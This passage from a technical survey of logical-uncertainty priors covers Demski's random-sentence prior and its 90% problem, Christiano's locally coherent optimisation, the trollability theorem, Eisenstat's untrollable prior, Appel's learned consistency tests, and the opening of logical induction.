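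The reader is right about a process that can draw only a, b, c and their negations. Hahn's answer was that the statement q, "exactly one of a, b and c is true", is also a sentence that the process can draw. Suppose that it draws a or "not a" first, then q or "not q", then settles b and finally c:

1. a is true with probability 1/2.
2. Whichever way a went, q is still possible and so is its negation, so q is true with probability 1/2. The combinations "a and q" and "not a and q" have probability 1/4 each.
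3. If a and q are both true, b and c must be false.
4. If a is false and q is true, exactly one of b and c is true, and a fair coin decides which.

Among the runs in which q is true, a is true in half, and b and c are true in a quarter each. These are the correct Bayesian conditional probabilities, but they are not 1/3 each. The symmetry argument fails because the patterns no longer start out equally likely. Drawing q directly gives extra weight to the patterns that fit it, and divides that weight according to what the process had already settled and what it settles next.

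The order matters, because if the process settles both a and b before q, the answer goes back to 1/3 for each. The 90% effect requires the process to settle the statistic before it has settled many of the claims, and with 10^100 claims it almost certainly will. If the statistic takes 300 symbols to write down, its length weight is 2^−300, so the process should draw it or its negation within roughly 10^90 draws, far too few to settle 2 × 10^99 claims.

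### Do simple rules outweigh the coin flips?

Demski found Hahn's example clarifying but wasn't sure it showed a serious fault. The calculation covers only theories that settle the claims by coin flips, though much simpler theories also fit the statistic. For example, "φ(n) is true exactly when 10 does not divide n" makes exactly 90% of the claims from 1 to 10^100 true. It takes only a few symbols, so the prior gives it far more probability than any particular list of coin flips. Under this rule φ(7) is certain, but averaged over many such rules, the probability of a claim about an arbitrary-looking number such as c might well be near 0.9.

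However, the combined weight of all such lists of coin flips, rather than the weight of any particular one, has to be compared with the combined weight of the simple rules. There are astronomically many such lists, and the process ends up with one of them whenever it draws the statistic before any rule that settles φ. Neither side calculated the lists' combined weight.

Another participant changed the example so that the observations rule out "10 does not divide n" and every other simple rule. Suppose the mathematician has checked a very large number of claims and found about 90% of them true, with no detectable pattern. Will the prior now give each unchecked claim a probability of 0.9, or will it still pull the probabilities of short ones towards 1/2?

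Demski answered that a theory can be simple without settling every claim. It might make φ(x) true whenever F(x) or G(x) is, and leave F and G unspecified. If these behave like independent fair coins, φ(x) has a probability of about 3/4. More elaborate combinations come closer to the observed frequency. With five unspecified properties, "F or G or H, or both I and J" is true with probability 29/32, or about 0.906. Evidence would favour theories of this sort over ones that make φ(x) true half the time.

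But Demski granted that the probabilities of short claims might still end up nearer to 1/2. The process will usually draw a claim shorter than the theory before it draws the theory, and settle the claim with a fair coin flip. A strict rule about divisibility would contradict half of the outcomes, so evidence for the rule is also evidence against those outcomes. A loose theory about F and G is compatible with either outcome, so evidence for it favors neither.

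Demski also argued that the prior can't do too badly where Solomonoff's kind of induction does well, because the two are not very different. The support for this is thin. Demski compares the prior with one based on random programs that print digits in any order and drop out if they contradict themselves. The 2012 paper only conjectures that if one prior gives a sequence probability p, the other gives it at least αp^β, for some fixed positive α and β. Even if that is true, with α = 1 and β = 3, a sequence with probability 1/1,000 under one prior could have probability one in a billion under the other. A user of the second might then need three times as much evidence to reach the same conclusion.

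Steiner questioned whether equal treatment is the right standard. Suppose φ is true of only one number in the range, and we know that φ has a short definition. Then that number has a short description too, so numbers with short descriptions should be more probable. By the same reasoning, if a simple rule picks out the tenth of the claims that are false, the false ones may well include more than their share of simple numbers. This would justify some departure from 0.9, but not when the claims have passed every test for patterns, which is the case that worried the workshop participants.

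One suggested remedy was to draw sentences from the finite pool with equal probability instead of favouring short ones. If the pool contains all the claims, they come up in a random order and each gets probability 0.9. Demski objected that the prior would no longer favour simple theories, although doing so was much of its purpose. The answers would also depend heavily on which sentences were in the pool.

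Hahn considered it more promising to change the information that the mathematician conditions on. Instead of learning that 90% of the claims are true, the mathematician would learn that a claim drawn at random according to its length weight is true with probability 90%. Short claims make up most of that average, so they could no longer be false half the time. The language of arithmetic has no symbol for the length weight, so this would require new symbols and coherence rules for them. Another idea used compression. A list of claims that are true 90% of the time carries only about 0.47 bits of information per claim, so a shorter list of other sentences could determine all of them, and the process could draw those sentences instead. Hahn ranked this idea lower, and none of the repairs was a finished proposal.

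## Local consistency checks in place of full coherence: Christiano's algorithm

Demski's process needs a complete test for contradictions, which no computer can perform. Paul Christiano's *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, published in June 2014, uses a weaker consistency requirement. It describes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. In the abstract, Christiano says the main difficulty is relaxing the rules of logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing useful inferences or correct updating.

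Steiner's summary in *Top down and bottom up logical probabilities* has four steps:

1. Choose a pool of sentences, and include the negation of each.
2. Run a quick check on pairs of sentences, and turn each logical relation it finds into a constraint on their probabilities.
3. Give each sentence a length weight, written μ.
4. Among the assignments that satisfy the constraints, choose the one closest to the weights.

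This is still a top-down method, but there are now finitely many conditions, and a computer can list them.

### Which contradictions to look for

*Local coherence* means obeying the coherence rules only where a quick check or a short proof inside the pool shows that they apply. For example, φ and "not not φ" must have the same probability, because a computer can quickly verify that they are equivalent. Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, calls the relation that Christiano defined for this purpose "trivial equivalence". A member of Eisenstat's reading group noticed that it resembles quantum logic, a weaker system that lacks some of the ordinary laws for "and" and "or".

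In a workshop note, Hahn considers only proofs made up entirely of sentences in the pool, as Gaifman did. A computer can search for such proofs by marking the axioms, then repeatedly marking every sentence in the pool that follows from marked ones in a single step, until a pass marks nothing new. Each pass except the last marks at least one sentence, so a pool of 1,000 sentences needs at most about 1,000 passes.

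*Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* defends a similar idea under the name "relative coherence". If the reasoner has found that φ and ψ conflict, then P(φ or ψ) must equal P(φ) + P(ψ). Otherwise, a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the reasoner could sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose. If the reasoner has refuted both φ and "not φ", no probabilities will satisfy even these weaker rules.

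### The optimisation problem

Christiano measures closeness to the weights by *cross-entropy*. In its standard form, the problem is to choose P so as to

minimise −Σ μ(φ) log P(φ), where the sum runs over the sentences in the pool,

subject to these constraints:

- P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), whenever all three sentences are in the pool.
- P(φ) = P(ψ), whenever the cheap check finds that φ and ψ are equivalent.
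- Accepted axioms have probability 1. Sentences already refuted have probability 0, and drop out of the sum.

The term −log P(φ) penalizes giving φ a low probability, and the penalty has more weight when φ is short. If nothing else in the pool bears on φ, the only trade-off is with "not φ". If we also measure length so that a sentence and its negation have equal weight, as Hahn does, both get probability 1/2, however long they are.

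Length matters when there are more options. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and A is one symbol shorter than the other two, so its weight is twice as large. If the pool contains only these sentences and their negations, the solution gives A a probability of 0.390 and the others 0.305 each. Making A much shorter would raise its probability towards 1/2, but never above it. If exactly two of the three were true, A would get 0.610 and the others 0.695 each. In both cases the shorter sentence is closer to 1/2, which is the pull that Garrabrant described in reply to Steiner.

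Hahn's note contains a simpler version, which Christiano suggested at the workshop because it would be easy to compute:

maximise −Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ), subject to local coherence.

The formula in the note lacks the minus sign, which must be a slip. For an undecided φ and its negation, each with weight 1, the sum of P log₂ P is −1 when both have probability 1/2, and 0 when one of them is certain. Maximising this sum would therefore make the reasoner certain of either φ or its negation, chosen arbitrarily.

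Both versions are *convex* problems, meaning that if two assignments satisfy the constraints, so does any weighted average of them, and the average scores at least as well as the worse of the two. An algorithm that keeps making small improvements therefore can't get stuck short of the best solution. With 1,000 sentences, there are 1,000 unknown probabilities and about 500,000 pairs to check, which is manageable.

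Full coherence is much harder to check. Even for sentences built only from "and", "or" and "not", checking it requires solving the NP-complete problem that Steiner's robot also faced. For sentences that also use "for all" and "there is", no algorithm can check it in general. Christiano's reasoner avoids this work, but as a result it may give a complicated contradiction a probability of 1/2.

### Which of the workshop's four properties it has

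| Property wanted at the 2013 workshop | Result |
|---|---|
| A computer can calculate the prior, and can quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom | Yes for the calculation, but fast updating has problems of its own |
| As the pool grows, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order of additions | Plausible, but not established by the convexity argument |
| A sentence of length ℓ that coherence allows has probability at least 2^−ℓ | Yes with cross-entropy, as far as local coherence permits; no with Hahn's weighted entropy |
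| If 90% of a long list of claims are true, each has a probability of about 0.9 | No, because short claims stay too close to 1/2 |

Hahn presented the weighted-entropy idea only as a way to get the first property.

The third property follows from cross-entropy in a few steps:

1. Let P be the best assignment and Q any other that satisfies the constraints. Every mixture of P and Q also satisfies them.
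2. Since P is the best, moving slightly from P towards Q can't reduce the cross-entropy. By calculus, Σ μ(φ)Q(φ)/P(φ) is therefore at most Σ μ(φ).
3. We can encode sentences so that the weights sum to at most 1. No term is negative, so each μ(φ)Q(φ)/P(φ) is at most 1.
4. If some permitted Q gives φ probability 1, then P(φ) is at least μ(φ), which is 2^−ℓ.

Under full coherence, step 4 applies to every sentence that could be true. Under local coherence, the constraints may allow φ a probability of at most 0.6, for example, in which case the guarantee is only 0.6 × 2^−ℓ.

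Weighted entropy gives no such protection. Suppose exactly one of four sentences is true. Three have the same length, and the fourth is ten symbols longer, so its weight is 1,024 times smaller. Under cross-entropy the fourth sentence has a probability of about 1 in 1,540, but under weighted entropy the odds against it are 2^1,024 to 1. A reasoner that started with those odds would need an enormous amount of evidence to give the fourth sentence a substantial probability.

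Length weights at least help with the second property. A comment on *Results from MIRI's December workshop* argues that if truth values are instead chosen at random for every sentence in the pool, the probabilities depend heavily on which sentences are in the pool and don't converge as it grows. With length weights, all the very long sentences together add little to the sum, so adding them changes the problem mainly through any new logical relations they reveal.

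The example with two true sentences out of three shows why the fourth property fails. If we add "90% of these claims are true" as a constraint, the probabilities of the short claims move less from 1/2, so those of the long claims must move further to satisfy it. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* later separated the task of respecting logical relations from the task of matching observed frequencies.

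### Checking all the pairs together

Rules that check only two sentences at a time can miss a conflict among three. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 1/2, and the reasoner knows that no two of them can both be true. Each pair is consistent, since one sentence could be true half the time and the other sentence the other half. But at most one of the three can be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, and here they total 1.5.

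Christiano's report contains a stronger test that still uses only pairs. Let ⊤ be a sentence that is always true, and put the probability of each pair's conjunction in a table:

| | ⊤ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose we choose a number for each sentence, multiply every entry in such a table by the numbers for its row and column, and add up the results. Mathematicians call the table, or matrix, *positive semidefinite* if this sum is never negative, whatever numbers we choose. If the probabilities are coherent, the sum can't be negative because it is the average value of a square, (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)². Here each c is the number chosen for a sentence, and each x is 1 if that sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

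With 1 for ⊤ and −1 for A, B and C, the sum comes to

1 − 3 + 3/2 = −1/2.

So no coherent assignment has these probabilities. The same choice of numbers works for any list of mutually exclusive sentences, and the sum is then 1 minus their total probability. For example, Steiner's robot at first gave each of the ten possible last digits of a prime a probability of 1/2. If it then learned only that no two of the answers could both be true, this test would require their total to fall from 5 to at most 1.

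The condition is still convex, and there are efficient methods for optimising under it, called *semidefinite programming*. Checking a table for 1,000 sentences takes on the order of a billion arithmetic steps, or about a second on a computer.

Some contradictions also pass this test. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 1/2, and any two of them are both true with probability 0.15. Then any two are also both false with probability 0.15, so they agree with probability 0.3. Among any three truth values, at least two must agree, so the agreement probabilities of the three pairs should add up to at least 1. They add up to only 0.9, yet the table is positive semidefinite. The table would fail the test only if the 0.15 were lowered to less than 0.125.

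Steiner sees checks on single pairs and proofs about arbitrary combinations as two points on a continuum, and refers readers to Christiano's semidefinite methods for more on what lies between them.

### Learning that a sentence is true

To learn from new information, a reasoner needs to know how its sentences are correlated. Steiner pointed out in the workshop discussion that the easiest way to record this is a truth table, but a truth table for 1,000 sentences has 2^1,000 rows. A table covering only pairs of sentences has about half a million different entries, but it doesn't contain enough information to work out its own new entries after an update.

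Suppose the reasoner learns A. It can calculate P(B given A) as P(A and B)/P(A), and do the same for C. But to fill in the new entry for "B and C", it needs P(A and B and C), which it never stored. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and consider three possible meanings of C:

| Meaning of C | P(B and C) after learning A | P(C) after learning A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B is true | 0 | 0 |
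| A third, unrelated coin flip | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A and B are both true or both false | 1/2 | 1 |

Before the reasoner learns anything, all three cases have the same table of pairs, with probability 1/2 for each sentence and 1/4 for each pair. A rule that uses only the table must give the same answer in all three.

*A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, which came out of conversations with Steiner at a MIRI workshop, compares several rules. One finds the maximum-entropy distribution over A, B and C alone, which requires solving only a cubic equation. In the coin example, this gives the middle row. But the reasoner has to repeat the calculation for every pair it updates, and the post does not settle whether the resulting table would still be positive semidefinite.

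Christiano's report instead treats truth values as if they could be any number and gives them a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Averages and pairwise covariances completely determine this distribution, so the missing triples no longer matter. To update, the reasoner looks for the closest distribution in which the new fact is certain. Eisenstat reports that the updating rule measures closeness by *Bregman divergence*, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Relative entropy and squared distance are special cases.

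The report's version sets all the averages to 0. As a result, its updated probabilities needn't agree with the usual formula P(φ and A)/P(A). The later post restores the formula by using the actual probabilities as averages. Write c(φ, ψ) for the covariance P(φ and ψ) − P(φ)P(ψ). After the reasoner learns A:

- The new P(φ) is P(φ and A)/P(A).
- The new covariance of φ and ψ is c(φ, ψ) − c(φ, A)c(ψ, A)/c(A, A).
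- The new P(φ and ψ) is this covariance plus the product of the new P(φ) and P(ψ).

After one update, the individual probabilities are now correct, but the probabilities of pairs may not be. Suppose φ implies A, with P(φ) = 0.1 and P(A) = 0.2. Learning A correctly raises P(φ) to 0.5. The probability of "φ and φ" should also be 0.5, but the rule gives 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. The rule fails here because the variance of a truth value increases when its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and in a normal distribution learning one quantity never increases the variance of another.

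Learning several facts at once can be worse. Suppose three sentences each have probability 1/3, and any two of them are both true with probability 0.01. If the reasoner learns that the first two are true, the formula gives the third a probability of about −0.78. The bell curve puts most of its weight where the three truth values add up to about 1, so when two of them are 1, the expected value of the third is close to −1.

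The post and its comments suggest several repairs. One adds a constraint that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but then the result depends on the order in which the reasoner learns things. Another confines the truth values to a sphere or a ball, which makes the distribution hard to calculate and probably loses the usual formula again.

A third suggestion returns to real truth values and uses the maximum-entropy distribution that fits all the pairs. As one comment points out, this is the Ising model from physics. Updating it requires a sum over all 2^n combinations of truth values, and no efficient method is known for the general case, although another comment calls it easy to compute. Exact calculation is feasible when the links between sentences form no loops, or only small clusters, as in the graphs that Williamson describes. Otherwise the reasoner has to approximate. So the algorithm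 can choose a starting assignment efficiently, but none of these rules updates it quickly and accurately without producing impossible values.

### Why give longer sentences less weight?

Steiner's objection to length weights also applies to this proposal. The weight does no harm for a single undecided sentence, since even a sentence of 1,000 symbols gets probability 1/2. The objection is stronger when there are several options. In the example with A, B and C, the reasoner favoured A only because A was one symbol shorter. If the reasoner adopted an abbreviation that made B the shortest, it would favour B instead, despite learning nothing about which was true.

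Steiner also gives the reply that the weight is essential for guarantees about learning. Christiano's abstract describes mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so that observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. Suppose a reasoner watches a calculator's display, and a theory T of ℓ symbols implies everything the display will show. T starts with a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, and the whole series of observations is at least as probable as T. Each time the reasoner gives the next observation a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the series so far at least halves, so this can happen at most ℓ times, however long the reasoner watches.

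This argument assumes that the reasoner recognises what T implies and updates by exact conditioning, so the approximate rules don't inherit the guarantee automatically.

One participant in the workshop discussion thought the preference for short sentences was only a trick to make infinite sums finite. A reasoner with a finite pool, on this view, could do without it and learn from experience whether simplicity was a good sign. Equal weights do work for a fixed pool. With about a million sentences, each would start with a probability of at least one in a million, and the reasoner would be caught out at most about 20 times. But if the pool contained all 2^300 strings of 300 binary symbols, the limit would be 300 even for a very short theory, and it would keep rising as the pool grew. Length weights give each theory a limit that doesn't depend on the pool. This justifies them as a way of dividing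 up the reasoner's attention, not as evidence about which sentences are true.

The same guarantee protects general statements from Wei Dai's objection. If U is 30 symbols long, its probability can't fall below about one in a billion, even if the reasoner derives 1,000 unchecked instances from it, whereas Steiner's robot would give U a probability of 1/(1 + 2^1,000).

How much the instances of U raise its probability depends on when the reasoner learns them. If the reasoner proves ten instances, adds them as constraints and then solves the optimisation problem, U gets probability 1/2 when nothing else in the pool bears on it, and it would get the same with ten million. To learn from the instances, the reasoner has to be unsure of them at first and then condition on them.

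Christiano has described a more general form of this difficulty as the "paradox of ignorance", which *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* discusses. A weak reasoner is surprised by each simple instance and becomes more confident in the general statement. A stronger one has already deduced those instances, so it has to look at harder cases that take more computation to learn as much. The post argues that this is reasonable if the stronger reasoner knows other causes that explain the instances, since it then has less need of the general statement to explain them. One reader replied that the "cause" may be just a direct calculation for each small number. If nobody selected those numbers to mislead, the results should still count in favour of the general statement, even though the reasoner calculated them itself.

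## Learning proofs one at a time: Eisenstat's prior

Several of the reasoners described so far learn a theorem by Bayesian conditioning, which drops the cases the theorem rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Abram Demski found a serious weakness in this method in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016). Someone who chooses which theorems to prove to the reasoner, and in what order, can push its beliefs up and down almost at will without saying anything false. Demski calls this person a troll.

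### Misleading someone with true theorems

Learning "A implies B" removes the case in which A is true and B is false, so it lowers P(A) unless that case already had probability 0. Demski's real-life example is the axiom of choice, which implies that a ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled as two balls of the same size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who finds that hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom. Similarly, learning "not A implies C" raises P(A), because it removes a case in which A is false.

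A and B need not be related, because in ordinary logic "A implies B" is true whenever B is. Let A be the twin prime conjecture and B the statement that the googolth digit of π is even, and suppose B is true. A troll with enough computing power to find the digit can prove "A implies B" without revealing the digit. A reasoner who gave A and B probability 1/2 each, and treated them as independent, now lowers the probability of A to 1/3.

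The troll can do this again with other digits. Suppose it proves n implications from A (to B₁, B₂, and so on) and m implications from "not A" (to C₁, C₂, and so on), and that all these sentences started out independent with probability 1/2. If A is true, all n of the Bs must be true, which had a chance of 2⁻ⁿ. If A is false, all m of the Cs must be true, which had a chance of 2⁻ᵐ. Therefore

P(A) = 2^m / (2^m + 2^n)

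With m = 0, this is the 1/(1 + 2^n) from Wei Dai's objection to maximum entropy.

| Latest theorem | n | m | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A implies B₁ | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| not A implies C₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| not A implies C₂ | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| A implies B₂ | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| A implies B₃ | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |

If the troll continues with two implications from "not A", then two from A, and so on, P(A) moves back and forth between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Longer runs give wider swings. For example, ten implications from A take P(A) from 1/2 to 1/1,025, and twenty from "not A" then take it to 1,024/1,025.

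If the troll later proves B₁ itself, "A implies B₁" stops counting against A. The troll can keep the swings going by proving new implications faster than it proves their conclusions. A reader of Demski's post noted that P(A) would stay within a narrower range, here from 1/3 to 1/2, if the theorem prover strictly alternated between the two sides. But a theorem prover doesn't have to work in that order.

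### The trolling theorem

The theorem doesn't need the sentences to be independent. In its simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the reasoner's probabilities have to meet three conditions:

- A computer can calculate them.
- They are *propositionally coherent*, meaning that they obey the coherence rules as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned. The reasoner may still fail to notice that "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" are equivalent.
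- No theorem of PA has probability 0. Demski calls this *weak non-dogmatism*.

For any sentence A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are then theorems of PA that push P(A) as close to 0 or 1 as the troll likes. The proof for pushing it down goes as follows:

1. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes. The self-referential program D, which showed that no algorithm can compute a coherent assignment over PA, rules this out too.
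2. Some theorem B must therefore have a probability of at most 1/2 given A. Otherwise every theorem would be above 1/2 given A and every refutable sentence below it, and calculating these probabilities would tell them apart.
3. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too. Learning it leaves the weight of "not A" as it was, but cuts the weight of A to that of "A and B", which is at most half as much. The odds on A fall by at least half.
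4. The new probabilities meet the same three conditions, so the troll can repeat the trick.

Step 2 assumes that the computer gives exact values. If it can only estimate them, the argument still works with 2/3 in place of 1/2, but the troll needs more theorems. To push P(A) up, the troll does the same with "not A".

The troll can make a reasoner almost certain of A even if PA refutes A, as long as the troll holds back the refutation.

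Demski's main version of the theorem concerns a reasoner who conditions on "B is provable" instead of on B. Demski designed this update so that a reasoner approves in advance of how it will respond to a proof. Such a reasoner is almost as easy to troll as one who conditions on B. The troll can insert extra theorems into any sequence of theorems so that the probabilities of some sentences swing back and forth, ever closer to 0 and 1. Demski saw a conflict here, because this update leaves a reasoner easy to manipulate, but a reasoner who updated in some other way would want to change its method.

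### Trolls that nobody sent

Demski worried more about reasoners trolling themselves than about hostile strangers, because a reasoner's own theorem prover might find proofs in a misleading order. The blogger nostalgebraist (2017), in a debate about Bayesian methods, calculated what happens when someone notices that each sentence in a chain implies the next. If ten sentences start out independent with probability 0.7, noticing the nine implications raises the probability of the last sentence to 0.99988. If they all start at 1/2 instead, the probability of the last rises to 10/11 and that of the first falls to 1/11. Anyone who thinks about a topic for long enough could produce such a chain without an adversary.

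The usual Bayesian reply is to take account of how the evidence was selected. A reasoner who suspects that someone is revealing only the coin flips that landed heads won't conclude that the coin is biased. Demski's *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016) shows that this reply largely fails. A troll with no cunning could go through the theorems of PA in a fixed order, B₁, B₂, B₃, …, and prove "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and so on.

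All these implications are true if A is false, so the weight of "not A" never changes. The weight of A shrinks to that of "A and B₁ and … and Bₙ". Suppose this weight levelled off above 0. After enough steps, all the remaining theorems together would have a probability above 2/3 given A and the earlier ones. Each theorem would then have a probability above 2/3 and each refutable sentence one below 1/3, so a computer could tell them apart, which is impossible. P(A) therefore tends to 0, even if the order is easy to predict and the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll.

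A reasoner that has already proved a theorem learns nothing when the troll presents it. But its probabilities then depend on the order in which it finds its own proofs.

The same calculation shows that a computable prior of this kind gives probability 0 to the theorems of PA all being true together. Demski and Garrabrant list endless oscillation as one thing that can go wrong when a Bayesian gives probability 0 to the true source of the data.

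### Eisenstat's change to the evidence

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that nobody can troll in this way, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), working partly from Eisenstat's notes. It keeps Demski's earlier process of drawing random sentences but changes two things:

- The process discards a sentence only if a truth table can show that it contradicts the ones already kept.
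- The reasoner treats the theorems seen so far as the opening of the sequence of sentences that the process keeps. When the nth theorem S arrives, it conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is S", not just on S.

Truth tables are finite, and the number of draws needed to settle A is predictable, as before. A computer can therefore calculate P(A) to any accuracy, whereas calculating the exact version of Demski's prior requires a halting oracle.

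A troll can move P(A) only so far while the theorems seen so far leave A open. μ(A) is the chance, always above 0, that a single draw produces A. The next sentence in the sequence is A with probability at least μ(A), since discarding other sentences can only increase that chance, so P(A) is at least μ(A). The next sentence could also be "not A", so P(A) is at most 1 − μ(not A). If μ(A) and μ(not A) are both 1/10, P(A) stays between 0.1 and 0.9 however many implications the troll proves, whereas ten implications were enough to push the earlier reasoner's probability below 1/1,000.

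Eisenstat's starting probabilities meet all three conditions of the trolling theorem, so a reasoner who used them but conditioned on "A implies B" in the ordinary way would still be trollable. Ordinary conditioning uses only the fact that the implication appears *somewhere* in the sequence, which is certain if A is false. The implication is far from certain to appear *next*, whether A is true or false, so seeing it next is weaker evidence against A. If the only other sentences the process can draw are A, B and their negations, all equally likely, seeing "A implies B" lowers P(A) from 1/2 to 3/8, compared with 1/3 for Steiner's robot.

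This blurs the line between top-down and bottom-up work. The prior is still top-down, since it is defined for every sentence at once from a weighting that the reasoner's information doesn't justify. But a more careful description of what the reasoner has learned makes it workable, and that is where bottom-up proposals begin.

### Why the probabilities settle down

P(A) could still swing forever between the limits of 0.1 and 0.9. Bayesians usually prove convergence with a *martingale*, a sequence of estimates in which the expected next value always equals the present one, because a bounded martingale converges with probability 1. That isn't enough here, because the probability is the reasoner's own and a troll can choose a sequence of proofs to which the reasoner gives probability 0.

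Demski's post instead gives an argument that covers every possible order of theorems, and a reader simplified one step of it. If a theorem settles A, there is nothing more to prove. Suppose that A stays open for ever, and that μ(A) is 0.01:

1. Choose a finite set of sentences that includes A and is large enough that the chance of drawing anything outside it is at most 0.0001.
2. Imagine drawing until A comes up. By then the process has settled A, since it either keeps A or has already kept something that rules it out. A is at least 100 times as likely to come up on any draw as all the outside sentences together, so there is a 99% chance that it comes up before any of them.
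3. There are only finitely many ways to label the sentences in the set true or false. Each new theorem may rule some of these out, but at some point this happens for the last time.
4. After that point, compare the process before and after any further theorem, using the same draws for both. The two runs agree about A unless an outside sentence comes up first. P(A) can therefore never again change by more than 0.01.

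A larger set in step 1 gives a tighter bound, so P(A) converges. The troll fails because it must keep finding new sentences to connect with A. The probabilities in μ sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences are likely to come up before A.

The same argument shows that the limit depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, because any order of the same theorems rules out the same labellings in the end. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA, although the process checks only truth tables. An undecidable sentence keeps a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This includes "PA is consistent" (if it is true), because PA never refutes the negation.

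As with the earlier convergence results, there is no useful rate, because the reasoner can't tell whether a future theorem will rule out another labelling.

### What the prior does not learn

The protection is weak for most sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more on each draw. If μ halves with each extra symbol, a sentence of 40 symbols has a lower limit of around one in a trillion. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account from March 2018, objected that the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still move across nearly the whole range. The same reader thought it unnatural to protect only a few members of a family such as Q(0), Q(1), Q(2), …. Another reader asked whether such beliefs mean anything if a troll can move them freely between the limits. The reply was that they converge, which is true but doesn't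 restrict how far they move beforehand.

The prior also loses one of the attractions of Demski's original, which was good at learning from instances. In the earlier example of a general statement U with ten instances, Demski's prior raised the probability of U to about 99.5% once all ten turned out to be true. With Eisenstat's update, the instances come first in the sequence instead of U. Learning that U implies the ten instances lowers the probability of U to about 1/11, and seeing them proved brings it back only to 1/2, as with Steiner's robot. Even ten million proved instances would bring it back only to 1/2, because a theorem can affect U only through what it rules out.

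According to nostalgebraist, the model conflicts with how people think about mathematics. Many people doubt that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) because so many ways it might have been true have failed. The consequences of a set of axioms are also fixed in advance, not drawn at random as we go along. A commenter on the illustrated version defended the result but called the method "a bit cheaty". After a long run of hand-picked theorems, the reasoner still expects the next one to come from the same distribution as before. It also expects to be told the answer to every question eventually, including those that PA cannot settle.

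Checking a list of sentences with truth tables can take exponential time, so the prior is computable but not practical. Nine days after Demski's post, Appel added another objection in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, that the reasoner has to handle "and", "or" and "not" perfectly. This objection also applied to the LessWrong proposal about primes.

### Learning the constraints

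Appel's post sketches a stronger prior that learns its consistency tests instead of starting with one. Each test is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a set time. Checking truth tables is one such test. Another might reject any list that contains both "program T outputs S" and "not S", which amounts to trusting T. The process repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random program, and add it to a collection of tests if it accepts the list so far within its time limit.
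2. Draw a sentence S, and run every test on the list with S added and on the list with "not S" added.
3. Remove any test that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. If some tests accept only S and others accept only "not S", choose between the two in proportion to the total weight of the tests on each side. Remove the tests on the losing side.

Tests that describe a real regularity in the theorems would survive for ever, while each mistaken test would eventually fail. Appel expected the real ones to dominate in the long run. The weighting in step 4 matters because the process will always find some new test that fits the past perfectly but makes a conflicting prediction about the next sentence. If a fair coin settled every such conflict, the process would keep getting half of them wrong.

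Appel described these properties as probable, not proved, and soon found a gap. A quick test can accept a list and later reject both ways of extending it. The reasoner would then become almost certain that a rule that had always held would one day fail. Appel suggested letting the process stop when this happens, and counting only the runs in which S or "not S" appears before then. A computer could still calculate the probabilities, though the bounds on the time needed are very loose. It was also still unclear how to combine the prior with ordinary prediction, since a process that must soon produce either S or "not S" rules out the belief that neither will appear for an astronomically long time.

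Appel's reasoner can come to trust whatever a program outputs without knowing in advance what the outputs will be, but no repair of this sort can let a computable, coherent reasoner work out where its theorems come from. Suppose the reasoner is certain that its informant states only truths, and comes to give probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that the informant will eventually state every theorem of PA. It must then already give each theorem at least 2/3 and each refutable sentence at most 1/3, and a computer could use these probabilities to tell the two apart. Since that is impossible, the reasoner can never become that confident of the hypothesis, even if it is true and every theorem so far has fitted it.

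## Prices that cannot be exploited: logical induction

In April 2016, MIRI announced that work led by Scott Garrabrant had split logical uncertainty into two problems and solved them separately. The first was to make a reasoner's probabilities respect logical relations between sentences long before it can prove those sentences. The second was to make the reasoner fall back on observed frequencies when it can find no better guide. Later that year, Garrabrant and colleagues found a single condition that implies both abilities. The condition is that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk when the reasoner's probabilities are used as prices.

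### Respecting relations before proving them

Suppose a program f outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but takes too long to run on large inputs. The sentences "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) = 2" are still easy to write down. A good reasoner should notice that exactly one of them is true for each n, and assign them probabilities that sum to 1 well before it can run f(n).

*Inductive Coherence* makes this precise for an algorithm that produces assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, … in successive rounds. A sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … is *quickly computable* if a program can list it in order and reach φₙ in time polynomial in n. The algorithm is *inductively coherent* if it meets three conditions:

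- Pₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction.
- Pₙ(φₙ) converges for every quickly computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next.
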